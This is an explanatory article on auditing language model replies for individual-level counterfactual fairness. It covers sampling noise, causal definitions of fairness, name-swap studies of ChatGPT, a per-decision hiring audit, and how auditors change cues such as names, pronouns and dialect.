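# Individual-level counterfactual fairness audits of language model responses

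## What does it mean to ask what a model would have said to the same user?

In an individual-level counterfactual fairness audit, the auditor examines one reply that a language model gave to one user and asks what the model would have written if that user's race, gender, age or other protected attribute had been different. The law forbids certain kinds of unequal treatment based on protected attributes. In most bias tests of language models, researchers run a model on many prompts, swap the names in them and report an average difference. That average describes the model's overall behavior, so a user with a complaint about one reply cannot learn from it whether that reply would have been different.

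Suppose Ashley asks a chatbot that remembers her name from an earlier conversation how to get promoted. It replies cautiously, "You might consider, if appropriate, taking on additional responsibilities." Her colleague Anthony asked the same question and was told, "You should take the lead on visible projects." Ashley suspects that her name made the difference. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), an audit of career advice, uses these two phrasings to illustrate how two users can both get a usable answer while one gets more encouragement.

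This set-up occurs in ordinary chatbot use. OpenAI's ChatGPT help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the user's name as its first example of a detail worth saving, and the chatbot can also draw on past chats. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI researchers Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) reported that ChatGPT had access to the name in roughly 15 per cent of a user's chats. The figure may well be higher now. Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that OpenAI was giving paying users in the United States a stronger memory system, with free users to follow within weeks. Stored names, pronouns and dialect are all examples of cues, meaning anything in the input from which a model can infer a protected attribute.

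### How a model samples a reply

The prompt is the text that the model receives. In a deployed chatbot it contains more than the user typed, since the software adds its own instructions, earlier messages and stored memories. The model reads the prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would come next. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

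$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service system with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question, or deny the request. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 per cent. Halving the temperature raises the probability of looking up the order to 86.9 per cent and reduces that of denying the request almost to zero. Doubling it to 2 changes these probabilities to 45.3 and 7.9 per cent.

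The software then picks a token at random. It lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number in that range, and takes the token whose segment contains the number. It adds the token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one. These random draws are the sampling noise in a reply. At a temperature of 1, about one customer in fifty gets the denial, even though every customer's prompt is the same. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, an early "might" in place of "should" can change the rest of a paragraph.

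An operator can remove the random draws by setting the temperature to zero, which in practice means always taking the top-scoring token, but replies still don't repeat exactly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the remaining variation to arithmetic. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order depends on which other requests the server processes in the same batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can change which one scores higher. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found, across several processors and models, that the same effect changes token probabilities when sampling is on, mostly those between 0.2 and 0.8.

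So Ashley and Anthony learn very little by comparing one reply each. Eloundou and colleagues show this with a real prompt, a request for five simple projects "for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's replies split 48 to 52 between the two readings with one of the two names in memory, and 5 to 95 with the other. Only repeated runs could show that the name had such a large effect. If the name had made no difference and both readings were equally likely for each user, one comparison in four would still have shown education for Ashley and engineering for Anthony.

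### Fairness towards whom, and compared with whom

Ashley's complaint concerns first-person fairness, Eloundou and colleagues' term for fairness towards the chatbot's user. Third-person fairness concerns people a system judges on someone else's behalf, such as job applicants or defendants awaiting sentence. One conversation can involve both. For example, if Lakisha asks a chatbot to help with a reference letter for Emily, the reply affects Emily as well as Lakisha.

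Research on algorithmic fairness developed around third-person cases, where outcomes are easier to compare. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes an audit in which the auditor neutralises the traits that stand in for protected attributes in one application, runs the scoring system again and measures how far that applicant's score moved. Ashley's outcome is a paragraph of advice, so somebody must decide which differences between two paragraphs count.

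Group fairness compares totals, so it can miss unfairness to individuals. One version, statistical parity, requires the people who receive a good outcome to have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives examples in which parity holds and individuals are still treated blatantly unfairly. Similarly, a chatbot might give timid career advice to women in engineering and bold advice to women in teaching, and do the reverse for men. Its averages for the two sexes could match perfectly, even though a woman in engineering would get more timid advice than a man in the same field.

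Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness instead: a system should treat similar people similarly. Their condition reads

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

where $d(x,y)$ measures how different persons $x$ and $y$ are for the task at hand, $M(x)$ is the probability distribution over outcomes that the system assigns to $x$, and $D$ is a distance between two such distributions. Because the condition governs distributions, it suits a system that picks its words by lot. Two people who count as identical for the purpose must face the same odds, though they may well receive different replies. The trouble lies in $d$. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the measure, or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they counted its justification among the hardest parts of their framework. It is hard to see who would supply one for people seeking a promotion.

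### The definition of counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, get round the search for a similar second person by comparing each individual with a counterfactual version of the same individual. A system is counterfactually fair if, for every output $y$ and every value $a'$ that the protected attribute could take,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

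A person's protected attribute $A$ has the value $a$, and their other observed traits $X$ have the values $x$. The system's output is $\hat{Y}$, and $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the output it would have given had the attribute been set to $a'$. That output can also depend on $U$, the unobserved background facts about the person. Counterfactual fairness means that this person's probability of receiving output $y$ is the same as it would have been had their attribute been $a'$.

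The condition after the vertical bar is the same on both sides, so the right-hand side is still about Ashley, a woman with her particular history, in a world where she had been a man. It is not about men who resemble her. Philosophers dispute whether such a world makes sense, especially when the attribute being changed is race.

The traits in $X$ may change when $A$ changes. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of a car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If a person's race changes in this model while their temperament stays the same, the colour of their car may change, and their premium with it. The premium therefore fails the test even though the insurer never looked at race.

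People who test language models usually use a simpler definition. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts a model as fair if its output stays the same when only the protected attribute in the input changes. This holds every other trait in the prompt fixed, including traits that might have been different if the user were of a different gender. The definition also compares outputs, whereas Kusner and colleagues compare probabilities. Taken literally, it would label almost any model that samples its responses unfair, since such a model often gives different answers to the same prompt.

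Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, keep the probabilities. They write two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only in their demographic wording, and require for every behaviour $h$ that

$$p(H(Y) = h \mid x) \approx p(H(Y) = h \mid x')$$

where $H(Y)$ stands for what matters in the reply $Y$: its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. That comes much closer to what Ashley cares about, because a harmless change of wording no longer registers as a difference. But Demir and colleagues concede that $H$ has no general form for open-ended text. In their own training method they replace it with a reward model, a program that scores the quality of replies.

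### Interventions and counterfactuals

Kusner and colleagues take the technical meaning of "had the attribute been different" from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In Pearl's framework, a causal model is a set of equations, each giving one observed quantity as a function of its causes and of unobserved background factors. Working out a counterfactual takes three steps. The first, abduction, infers the background factors from what actually happened. The second, action, sets the attribute to its other value and leaves the remaining equations unchanged. The third, prediction, recomputes the outcome from the altered equations and the inferred background factors.

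An ordinary experiment leaves out the first step, abduction, and a guessing game from Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, shows why that matters. A player wins a dollar for correctly guessing the toss of a fair coin and loses a dollar for a wrong guess. In an experiment, people told to guess heads win half the time, as do people told to guess tails, so the choice of guess has no effect on the chance of winning. Yet a player who has just guessed heads and won knows that tails would have lost. The player infers from the win that the coin landed heads (abduction), changes the guess to tails (action) and works out the result (prediction). The experiment is an intervention that measures what happens on new tosses, whereas the counterfactual concerns the toss that has already happened.

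In a language model, the random draws play the part of the coin. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a model whose output gives blue as its favourite colour and describes it as the colour of the sea. If someone replaces "blue" with "purple" and lets the model continue with fresh random draws, the new text includes thanks to the user for asking. The thanks can't be attributed to the change of colour, because a rerun with "blue" left in place also produces them. The new text parallels the original, with purple described as the colour of lavender, only when the draws are kept the same, under an assumption about how the sampler uses them.

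In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in general terms between an intervention, which yields new samples unrelated to the original one, and a counterfactual, which concerns the sample already drawn. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that data from interventions almost always leave counterfactual questions undetermined. An auditor could run Ashley's question a million times under Anthony's name and, without some further assumption about the sampler, still not know what reply she would have received under that name.

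### Three levels of test

Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, argues that claims about populations ("drinking hemlock causes death") and claims about single cases ("drinking hemlock killed Socrates") differ only in how much evidence about the situation goes into the calculation. Philosophers have often treated them as different in kind. Audits of language models can usefully be classified by how much of this evidence they use. All of them start from a swap test, in which the auditor runs the model on two inputs that differ only in signs of a protected attribute and compares the outputs.

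A population-level test keeps the model and a collection of prompts fixed, swaps the cue in each prompt, and averages the results. It might show that, across ten thousand requests for career advice, users with women's names get bold advice 50 per cent of the time and users with men's names 52 per cent. OpenAI's name study is a test of this kind. The result need not hold for any particular request. When Eloundou and colleagues changed "5" to "some" in the prompt about ece projects, the difference between the two names disappeared.

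In a prompt-level test, the auditor starts from Ashley's own prompt, including whatever else the chatbot had stored about her, keeps the model version and settings she used, and changes only the cue. The auditor samples many replies under each value of the cue and compares the two distributions. If bold advice appears in 45 per cent of replies to Ashley and 60 per cent of replies to Anthony, the name has lowered her chance of getting it on this question by 15 percentage points, whatever the average effect across other users. Counterfactual fairness applies at this level because Kusner and colleagues' definition compares probabilities for one individual.

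A response-level test also holds fixed the reply that Ashley received and, through it, the draws that produced it. The quantity it seeks is

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'} \neq y \mid x, a, \hat{Y} = y)$$

where the background facts $U$ now include the random draws. This is the probability that the reply would have been different, given that it was in fact $y$. Kusner and colleagues mention a textbook example by Pearl and co-authors that conditions on the observed output in this way; their own definition leaves it out. If the auditor knows the draws and exactly how the sampler would have used them under the other name, the answer is a plain yes or no. Otherwise it is a probability, and it depends on a coupling, an assumption about how the draws in the actual case relate to those in the imagined one.

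Prompt-level and response-level tests are both individual audits, since each begins with one user's case, but their results can differ. A model may be less likely to give bold advice to women and still have given Ashley the same reply she would have received as a man. It may also be equally likely to give bold advice under either name, and so satisfy counterfactual fairness, even though Ashley would have received a bolder reply under the other name on that occasion.

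## What do population-level swap tests show, and what can they not say about one user?

Most published evidence of name bias in language models comes from population-level tests, whose design goes back to experiments on human employers. In these experiments, called correspondence studies, researchers answer real job advertisements with invented applications, put names that suggest different groups on comparable résumés, and count the replies. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Eloundou and colleagues report that white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg drew callbacks at a rate 50 per cent higher than distinctly Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

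A gap like that is strong evidence about employers in general, because the researchers choose which name goes on which application. It is much weaker evidence about any one rejection. Suppose nine of every hundred applications got a callback under Emily's name and six under Lakisha's. Then at least three of every hundred applications in Lakisha's name failed because of the name. The number could be as high as nine if the six employers who called Lakisha would all have rejected Emily. The counts don't show which of Lakisha's 94 rejections depended on her name, and an employer who has already read an application can't judge it afresh under the other name.

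Researchers can give a language model the same application a thousand times under each name, but they have mostly used repeated testing to average over more prompts. Their early audits of hiring and similar decisions disagreed even about the direction of the bias. In their review of this work, Eloundou and colleagues cite Tamkin and colleagues (2023), who found that the odds of a favourable decision were about 34 per cent higher for women than for men. If a man had a 50 per cent chance of a favourable decision, a woman's chance would be about 57 per cent. Haim and colleagues (2024) reported systematic discrimination against women and minorities. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that salary recommendations varied by up to 5 per cent between groups, and Morehouse and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's gender associations had little effect when it evaluated cover letters. These audits used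 different models and tasks, all from before 2025, so they don't establish which group a current model would favour.

### OpenAI's test of names in ChatGPT

Those studies mostly put the model in the employer's position. OpenAI's name study instead tested what happens to the person typing, starting from real users' prompts. Eloundou and colleagues used a language model to sort about 11.4 million of the messages that paying ChatGPT users had sent between late 2023 and 9 January 2024 by task. About 30 per cent fitted one of 66 common tasks, such as writing a story, debugging code or giving career advice. After capping the number of prompts per task and removing duplicates, the researchers had 1.1 million prompts.

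They then replayed these prompts under different names. For each demographic group, they drew two names at random, which gave four cross-group comparisons per prompt. They used 30 names to compare men and women, and 320 for comparisons that also involved race. They replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply might have led the user to write a different second message. They tested six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview.

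To find harmful stereotypes, the researchers gave pairs of replies to a language-model judge, GPT-4o, without telling it which name had produced which reply. The judge had to decide whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, whether the opposite assignment would, or whether neither would. For a prompt $x$, the forward rate $h_F(x)$ is the probability that a random pair of replies fits the stereotype as actually assigned. The reverse rate $h_R(x)$ is the probability that the pair fits it the wrong way round. The reported figure is the net rate:

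$$h(x) = h_F(x) - h_R(x)$$

The reason for subtracting the reverse rate is easiest to see with the ambiguous request for "ece" projects. Let $p$ be the probability of an education reply under a woman's name and $q$ the probability under a man's name. Suppose the judge counts education for her and engineering for him as the stereotype. The two replies come from separate random draws, so

$$h_F = p(1-q), \qquad h_R = (1-p)q, \qquad h_F - h_R = p - q$$

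If the model ignores the name and $p$ and $q$ are both 50 per cent, the forward and reverse rates are both 25 per cent, so the net rate is zero. If $p$ is 50 per cent and $q$ is 10 per cent, the forward rate is 45 per cent and the reverse rate is 5 per cent. The net rate is then 40 per cent, which is the difference the name makes to the probability of an education reply.

The net rate for gender, averaged over random English chats, was below 0.1 per cent for every model. It was higher in open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, exceeded 2 per cent when asked to write a story, while the other five stayed below 1 per cent on every task. Across the 66 tasks, reverse rates were about a tenth of forward rates. If chance had produced most of the stereotyped pairs, the two rates would have been about equal, so the name seems to have a real but small effect. For GPT-4o mini,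 rates were roughly twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile the user had written.

The researchers found no statistically significant differences between groups in the quality of replies, including accuracy and clarity. Harmful-stereotype ratings were generally lower for race than for gender, but the judge's ratings matched human ratings less closely for race, which makes the comparison less reliable.

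The researchers used the same method to measure the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for preferred replies. In four models, it made gender stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times less frequent on tasks that the researchers had picked because they showed bias. Before this stage, GPT-4o mini answered the prompt "What is 44:4" by telling a user named Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and a user named Anthony about chromosomes. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. The researchers point out that one pair of replies proves nothing, so the evidence for the improvement is the change in the averages.

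A third measure covered any consistent difference between the replies, harmful or not. The judge picked the reply to the woman's name as simpler in language in 52.1 per cent of pairs, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. With 100,000 prompts, this gap is statistically significant. A woman who thinks that ChatGPT talks down to her still can't learn much from it, because the gap could reflect a slight difference for everyone or a larger one in a minority of conversations.

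### The same test on newer models

The models in that study are now old, but OpenAI still uses a version of the test. OpenAI describes it in the 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report released with the model. In a short conversation, a user gives a name, the model greets the user by that name, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." OpenAI selected the test's more than 600 prompts because GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias on them. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.1, and its result fell within the confidence intervals of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI also ran the test on GPT-5.6.

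OpenAI divides the measured score by ten before publishing it because it considers the prompts about ten times harder than ordinary traffic. The published score is therefore an estimate for typical use, but the tenfold ratio may not hold for new models. The test uses prompts on which GPT-4o mini was biased. If a later model improved on those prompts but acquired different biases elsewhere, its score would fall and the estimate for typical use would be too low. A stable score from one model to the next is better evidence that bias hasn't grown on the kinds of request in the test than on other kinds.

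The system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 each have a section on bias. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no such section among its main chapters on safety, robustness, health, hallucinations and alignment. OpenAI may well still run the test internally.

### How an average can hide large effects

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor collects 1,000 requests for career advice, half from engineers and half from teachers, and runs each one many times under a woman's name and many times under a man's name.

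| Prompts | Bold advice, woman's name | Bold advice, man's name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from engineers | 40% | 60% | −20 points |
| 500 from teachers | 60% | 40% | +20 points |
| All 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The average effect is zero, even though the name changes every user's chance of bold advice by 20 percentage points. If Ashley is an engineer, the model would pass the population-level test despite having lowered her chance by a third.

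Some cancellation of this kind can also happen in OpenAI's metric, because a prompt on which the model goes against the stereotype gets a negative score and offsets a positive one. Eloundou and colleagues rarely saw negative scores, which suggests that cancellation did little to lower their stereotype rates. Cancellation could affect their measures of style more, because a model could easily use simpler language for women on some topics and for men on others.

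If an auditor averages the sizes of the differences and ignores their signs, opposite effects no longer cancel out, but neither does sampling noise. Suppose a model ignores names and gives bold advice half the time. If the auditor draws ten replies per name for each prompt, the two rates will differ by about 18 points on average by chance. That is nearly as large as the real 20-point effect in the table. Drawing 1,000 replies per name reduces the average chance difference to below 2 points, but requires a hundred times as many replies. The auditor also needs to know how much a harmless change, such as a paraphrase, would have changed the result.

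A small average can also come from a few large effects. If the name makes no difference to 990 of another 1,000 prompts and changes the probability by 50 percentage points on the other ten, the average effect is half a point. The average would be the same if the name had shifted the probability by half a point on every prompt. So the average alone doesn't show whether ten users have a serious complaint or no user has much to complain about.

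OpenAI's own example shows that effects of this size exist, since the name moved the odds on the "ece" prompt by more than 40 points. If one prompt in about 450 behaved like that, the judge rated every such difference as a stereotype, and the name had no effect on any other prompt, the average would be about 0.1 per cent, the upper limit that Eloundou and colleagues reported for random chats. Their breakdown by task shows that stories produce more stereotyped differences than most other requests, but it can't show which prompts are affected, because each task contains thousands of different requests.

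*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) presents a framework that searches for concentrated effects. A program scores a chatbot's replies for bias, alters the questions whose replies scored highest, and moves on to new subjects, gradually finding areas such as parental care where the user's sex is more likely to matter. The questions can state the attribute outright or only hint at it through a first name. This kind of search is better than a random sample at showing that prompts that elicit bias exist, but worse at showing how common they are, because it seeks them out. It also doesn't help a user whose question it never tried.

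### An audit that re-scores each decision

Jay Barach's *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* turns the order around and starts from individual decisions. The audited system gives each applicant a score and advances those above a threshold. For the rerun, the auditor gives the applicant the protected traits of the advantaged group and leaves qualifications alone. If $s(x)$ is the original score and $s(x')$ the new one, the effect on this applicant is

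$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x')$$

The audit flags a decision if the swap moves the applicant's score across the threshold. In one case, an applicant was rejected with a score of 28.1, but after the swap would have advanced with a score of 66.3.

Barach tested the method on a public census dataset, using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for advancing to the next round. The protected traits were sex, race and being over forty. In the test set of 14,653 people, the swap changed 8.0 per cent of decisions. The audit was mainly meant to find rejections that would have become offers to advance, which made up only 0.9 per cent of all decisions. In the other 7.1 per cent, the person had advanced and would have been rejected after the swap.

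In the main result, ranking decisions by the size of $\Delta$ identified the changed ones with an area under the curve of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for ranking people by whether they belonged to a disadvantaged group. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen changed decision ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Reviewing the 5 per cent of decisions with the largest $\Delta$ found 55 per cent of the harmed applicants, compared with 6 per cent when reviewers went by group membership.

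These numbers are less impressive than they look. A decision counts as biased if the swap changes it, and the method then ranks decisions by how far the same swap moved the score, so some agreement is guaranteed. Even a ranking by closeness to the threshold, which uses no information about the swap, reached 0.883. An auditor who has run the swap on everyone can also find every harmed applicant, as the audit defines harm, by listing the rejections that the swap reversed (about 130 in this test set). They don't need to review 5 per cent of decisions to find half of them. The comparison does show that group membership is a poor guide to which individuals a system has harmed, even when the system is severely biased against the group.

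The explanations that accompany the flags need separate checking. For the applicant whose score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, the audit attributes 9.83 points to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race. These total about 21.5 points, but the measured change was 38.1. The breakdown comes from a simpler linear model fitted to the system's scores, so an applicant challenging a rejection would do better to rely on the measured change.

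Barach built the audited systems from logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a list of traits into a probability, and did not test a commercial hiring product. The formula always gives the same score for the same traits, so a single rerun shows what it would have done. A chatbot's responses vary randomly, so one rerun can't separate the effect of the name from that variation. The method also needs a threshold that divides good outcomes from bad ones, and a paragraph of career advice doesn't have one.

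In the audit's census data, the individual effects averaged to a gain of 7.49 points for men and a loss of 7.95 points for women, consistent with the known gap between the groups. An auditor who has every individual's result can compute these averages, but can't recover the individual results from the averages alone.

### Does passing the individual test guarantee equality between groups?

Barach also tried changing every flagged decision to its swapped outcome. This raised women's rate of advancing from about 8 per cent of men's rate to about 45 per cent, still far below the 80 per cent that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. The swap left education and working hours unchanged, and these differ between men and women in the census data. So a system can pass this simple swap test for every individual and still produce very unequal results for groups.

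Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness is more demanding, because it lets traits such as working hours change if sex influences them. Researchers disagree about whether meeting this definition is equivalent to meeting demographic parity (also called statistical parity), which requires each group to have the same distribution of outcomes. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that it is. If so, an auditor could compare group averages instead of working out difficult counterfactuals.

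Their argument from the individual to the group goes as follows. Suppose that each woman has the same chance of a good outcome as she would have had as a man. Averaging over all women, their actual success rate equals the rate they would have had as men. Now suppose also that the unobserved background traits $U$ have the same distribution among women and men. Then the rate that women would have had as men is simply the rate that men actually have:

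$$P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a')$$

The first equality comes from counterfactual fairness and the second from the assumption about background traits. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for university admissions if there is no confounding, meaning no hidden factor linked to both a person's sex and the outcome. Kusner and colleagues had already given conditions for it in an appendix to their original paper.

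The condition can easily fail for a chatbot. Suppose the company's advertising attracted older women and younger men, and the chatbot gives more cautious advice to older people regardless of sex. Each woman would have received the same advice if she had been a man of the same age, so the chatbot is counterfactually fair with respect to sex, but women as a group still get more cautious advice. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts the implication in the simple case but points out that it fails in others, including some where the system uses traits that the protected attribute did not cause.

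The other direction, from the group to the individual, is more fiercely disputed. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any system that satisfies demographic parity and define each person's hidden trait as the score the system gave them. A new system then outputs this trait. By construction, the trait doesn't depend on the protected attribute, so changing the attribute doesn't change the output, which makes the new system counterfactually fair.

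Silva, a co-author of the original paper on counterfactual fairness, objects that this treats a mathematical construct as if it were a fact about people. Calling a woman's score her hidden trait doesn't show that she would have kept it as a man. Silva's counterexample is a system that measures how far each person stands above or below the average of their own group, in units of that group's spread. Both groups then have identical distributions of scores, so parity holds. But consider a woman with a score of $s$. In Silva's set-up, the score she would have had as a man follows a normal distribution with

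$$\text{mean } \rho s, \qquad \text{variance } 1-\rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's trait as a woman and the same person's trait as a man. If $\rho$ is 1, she keeps her score. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and she is two units above average, she could expect to be only one unit above average as a man. If $\rho$ is 0, her high score as a woman says nothing about how she would have done. The system is counterfactually fair only in the first case, and no data can tell the auditor which case is the real one, since each person appears in the records with one sex.

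Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a system with demographic parity can fail the individual test once someone has specified a causal model. Their result applies when they are given only the system and can build any causal model they choose. The theorem is correct as stated but of little help to an auditor, who has to describe what would have happened to an actual person and can't pick whichever description makes the system pass.

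The chatbot in the table of engineers and teachers would also satisfy parity if equal numbers of men and women sent each kind of request, but rerunning Ashley's request under a man's name would still show a 20-point difference. Comparing groups is more useful when it finds a gap. Rosenblatt and Witter note that their first argument also works in reverse, so unequal outcomes are enough to show that a system is not counterfactually fair, provided there is no confounding. Finding out whether Ashley is affected requires a test on her own prompt.

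## How can a user's race or gender be changed in a conversation?

A chatbot receives only text, so an auditor can change Ashley's gender only by changing the gender cues in that text. Every cue also conveys other information, so the choice of cue partly determines what the test measures.

### Names, pronouns and explicit statements

A first name is the easiest cue to change because it is often stored in a single line. Eloundou and colleagues report that the user's name was the most common single item in ChatGPT's memory. But names also signal class, age and religion. If an auditor replaces Emily with Lakisha, the model may respond to assumptions about income as well as race.

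Researchers limit this problem by using several names per group and balancing the lists. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) used a name for a group only if 90 per cent of the North Carolina voters with that name belonged to it, and they controlled for the traits they weren't testing. Their results therefore describe distinctive names, and many people have names that reveal much less. No first name reliably marks a person as non-binary, so they used unisex names for that group. A name swap also doesn't change the user's writing, so it misses any bias that depends on how people write or what they write about.

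Pronouns signal gender but not race. Users mostly call themselves "I", so "she" and "he" refer to them mainly in text they paste in, such as a reference letter. Other words can also indicate a user's gender. If Ashley mentions her husband and the auditor changes only her name to a man's name, the new user is a man with a husband, so the test changes sexual orientation as well as gender. If the auditor also changes "husband" to "wife", the couple stays heterosexual, but the spouse's gender changes too. The right edit depends on whether traits associated with gender should also change.

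An explicit statement such as "I am a Black man" conveys the attribute most clearly and adds little else to the text. But people seldom introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, and a model may treat the statement as a request to consider race. Weeber and colleagues compared six ways of conveying age, gender or race to seven models. Explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons, while names in the system prompt (the operator's instructions that precede the conversation) did so in only one.

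Weeber and colleagues attribute the gap partly to position, since the user's message comes later and closer to the question. They note that Neumann and colleagues (2025) found the opposite, with more bias when the information was in the system prompt. An auditor should therefore put the new name exactly where the old one was. A stored profile needs more care because it may contain several cues. If the auditor changes Ashley to Anthony but leaves a note about maternity leave, the model receives contradictory information.

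### Dialect and writing style

Dialect can have a different effect from an explicit label. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but almost none when the request was in dialect.

The best-known evidence comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers adapted the matched guise test from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They gave language models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy".

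In one version of the test, each standard text was a translation of the dialect text, so the meaning stayed the same. This better isolates the effect of dialect. In the other version, the two sets of texts also differed in content, which is more realistic. The results were broadly the same in both.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's strongest associations with African Americans were all positive when the researchers asked about them directly, but their strongest associations with writers of African American English were all negative. The models tested also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs, and in a hypothetical murder case they chose the death penalty more often for defendants whose statements were in the dialect. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text showed that a general dislike of non-standard writing couldn't adequately explain the results.

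Some newer models still show this bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and a small GPT-4 model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, including intelligence and rudeness. The versions in African American English got worse ratings, and the gap grew when a model rated both versions together. Naming the dialect increased the bias, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found more favourable attitudes when race was explicit. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended the method to judgements about housing and to two Nigerian varieties of English, and found bias related to both race and the prestige of the variety.

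Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) studied advice to users in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, which is closer to Ashley's situation than rating a stranger's tweet. They sent 14.8 million prompts with first-person questions about health, salary and law to Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and GPT-5.2, and cued the user's race in four ways. They also asked each model to infer the user's race. The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue for which the model answered "Black".

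| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | about 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | about 0% | under 2% |

OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that the user was Black, yet dialect shifted its answers more than those of the other two models, by between 4 and 8 per cent depending on the subject. The model may have reacted to grammar or reading level without classifying the user by race, though a model's answer about a user's race is an imperfect guide to what influences it internally. An auditor who finds such a difference can conclude that the user's dialect changed the reply, but needs a further argument about how closely dialect and race are connected to conclude that race changed it.

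### Topics in earlier messages

A user's earlier conversations can affect advice in a similar way. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added the same questions about salary, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of more than 34,000 conversations between people and chatbots, then compared the answers of three open models.

Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. Topics predicted the answers better than the user's demographics did. People who had discussed luxury travel got higher figures, and people who had discussed job searches or tight budgets got lower ones. In one analysis of Llama's salary advice, a statistical model that included topics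 and other features of the conversation explained 78 per cent of the variation.

Topics also differ between groups. Younger users talk more about looking for work, which helps explain why they get slightly lower salary recommendations. This can happen without the models guessing anyone's age. When the researchers asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess users' traits from their conversations, it guessed age and ethnicity no better than a rule that always picks the largest group, though it did beat that rule for gender.

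An auditor can't swap a topic as easily as a name. If Ashley's earlier questions about job hunting lowered the salary the chatbot recommended, rerunning the conversation with the same history under the name Anthony would show no difference. The auditor could replace the history with one about luxury travel, but that would show the effect of the history, not what Ashley would have talked about had she been a man.

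### How auditors edit the text

The simplest method uses a program that looks up each gendered word in a list and replaces it. This is easy to run and inspect, but some English words have more than one possible replacement. For example, "her" should become "his" in "her manager" but "him" in "the manager promoted her". A related method fills names or group labels into ready-made sentences, called templates. This keeps the grammar under control, but the sentences don't look much like real requests.

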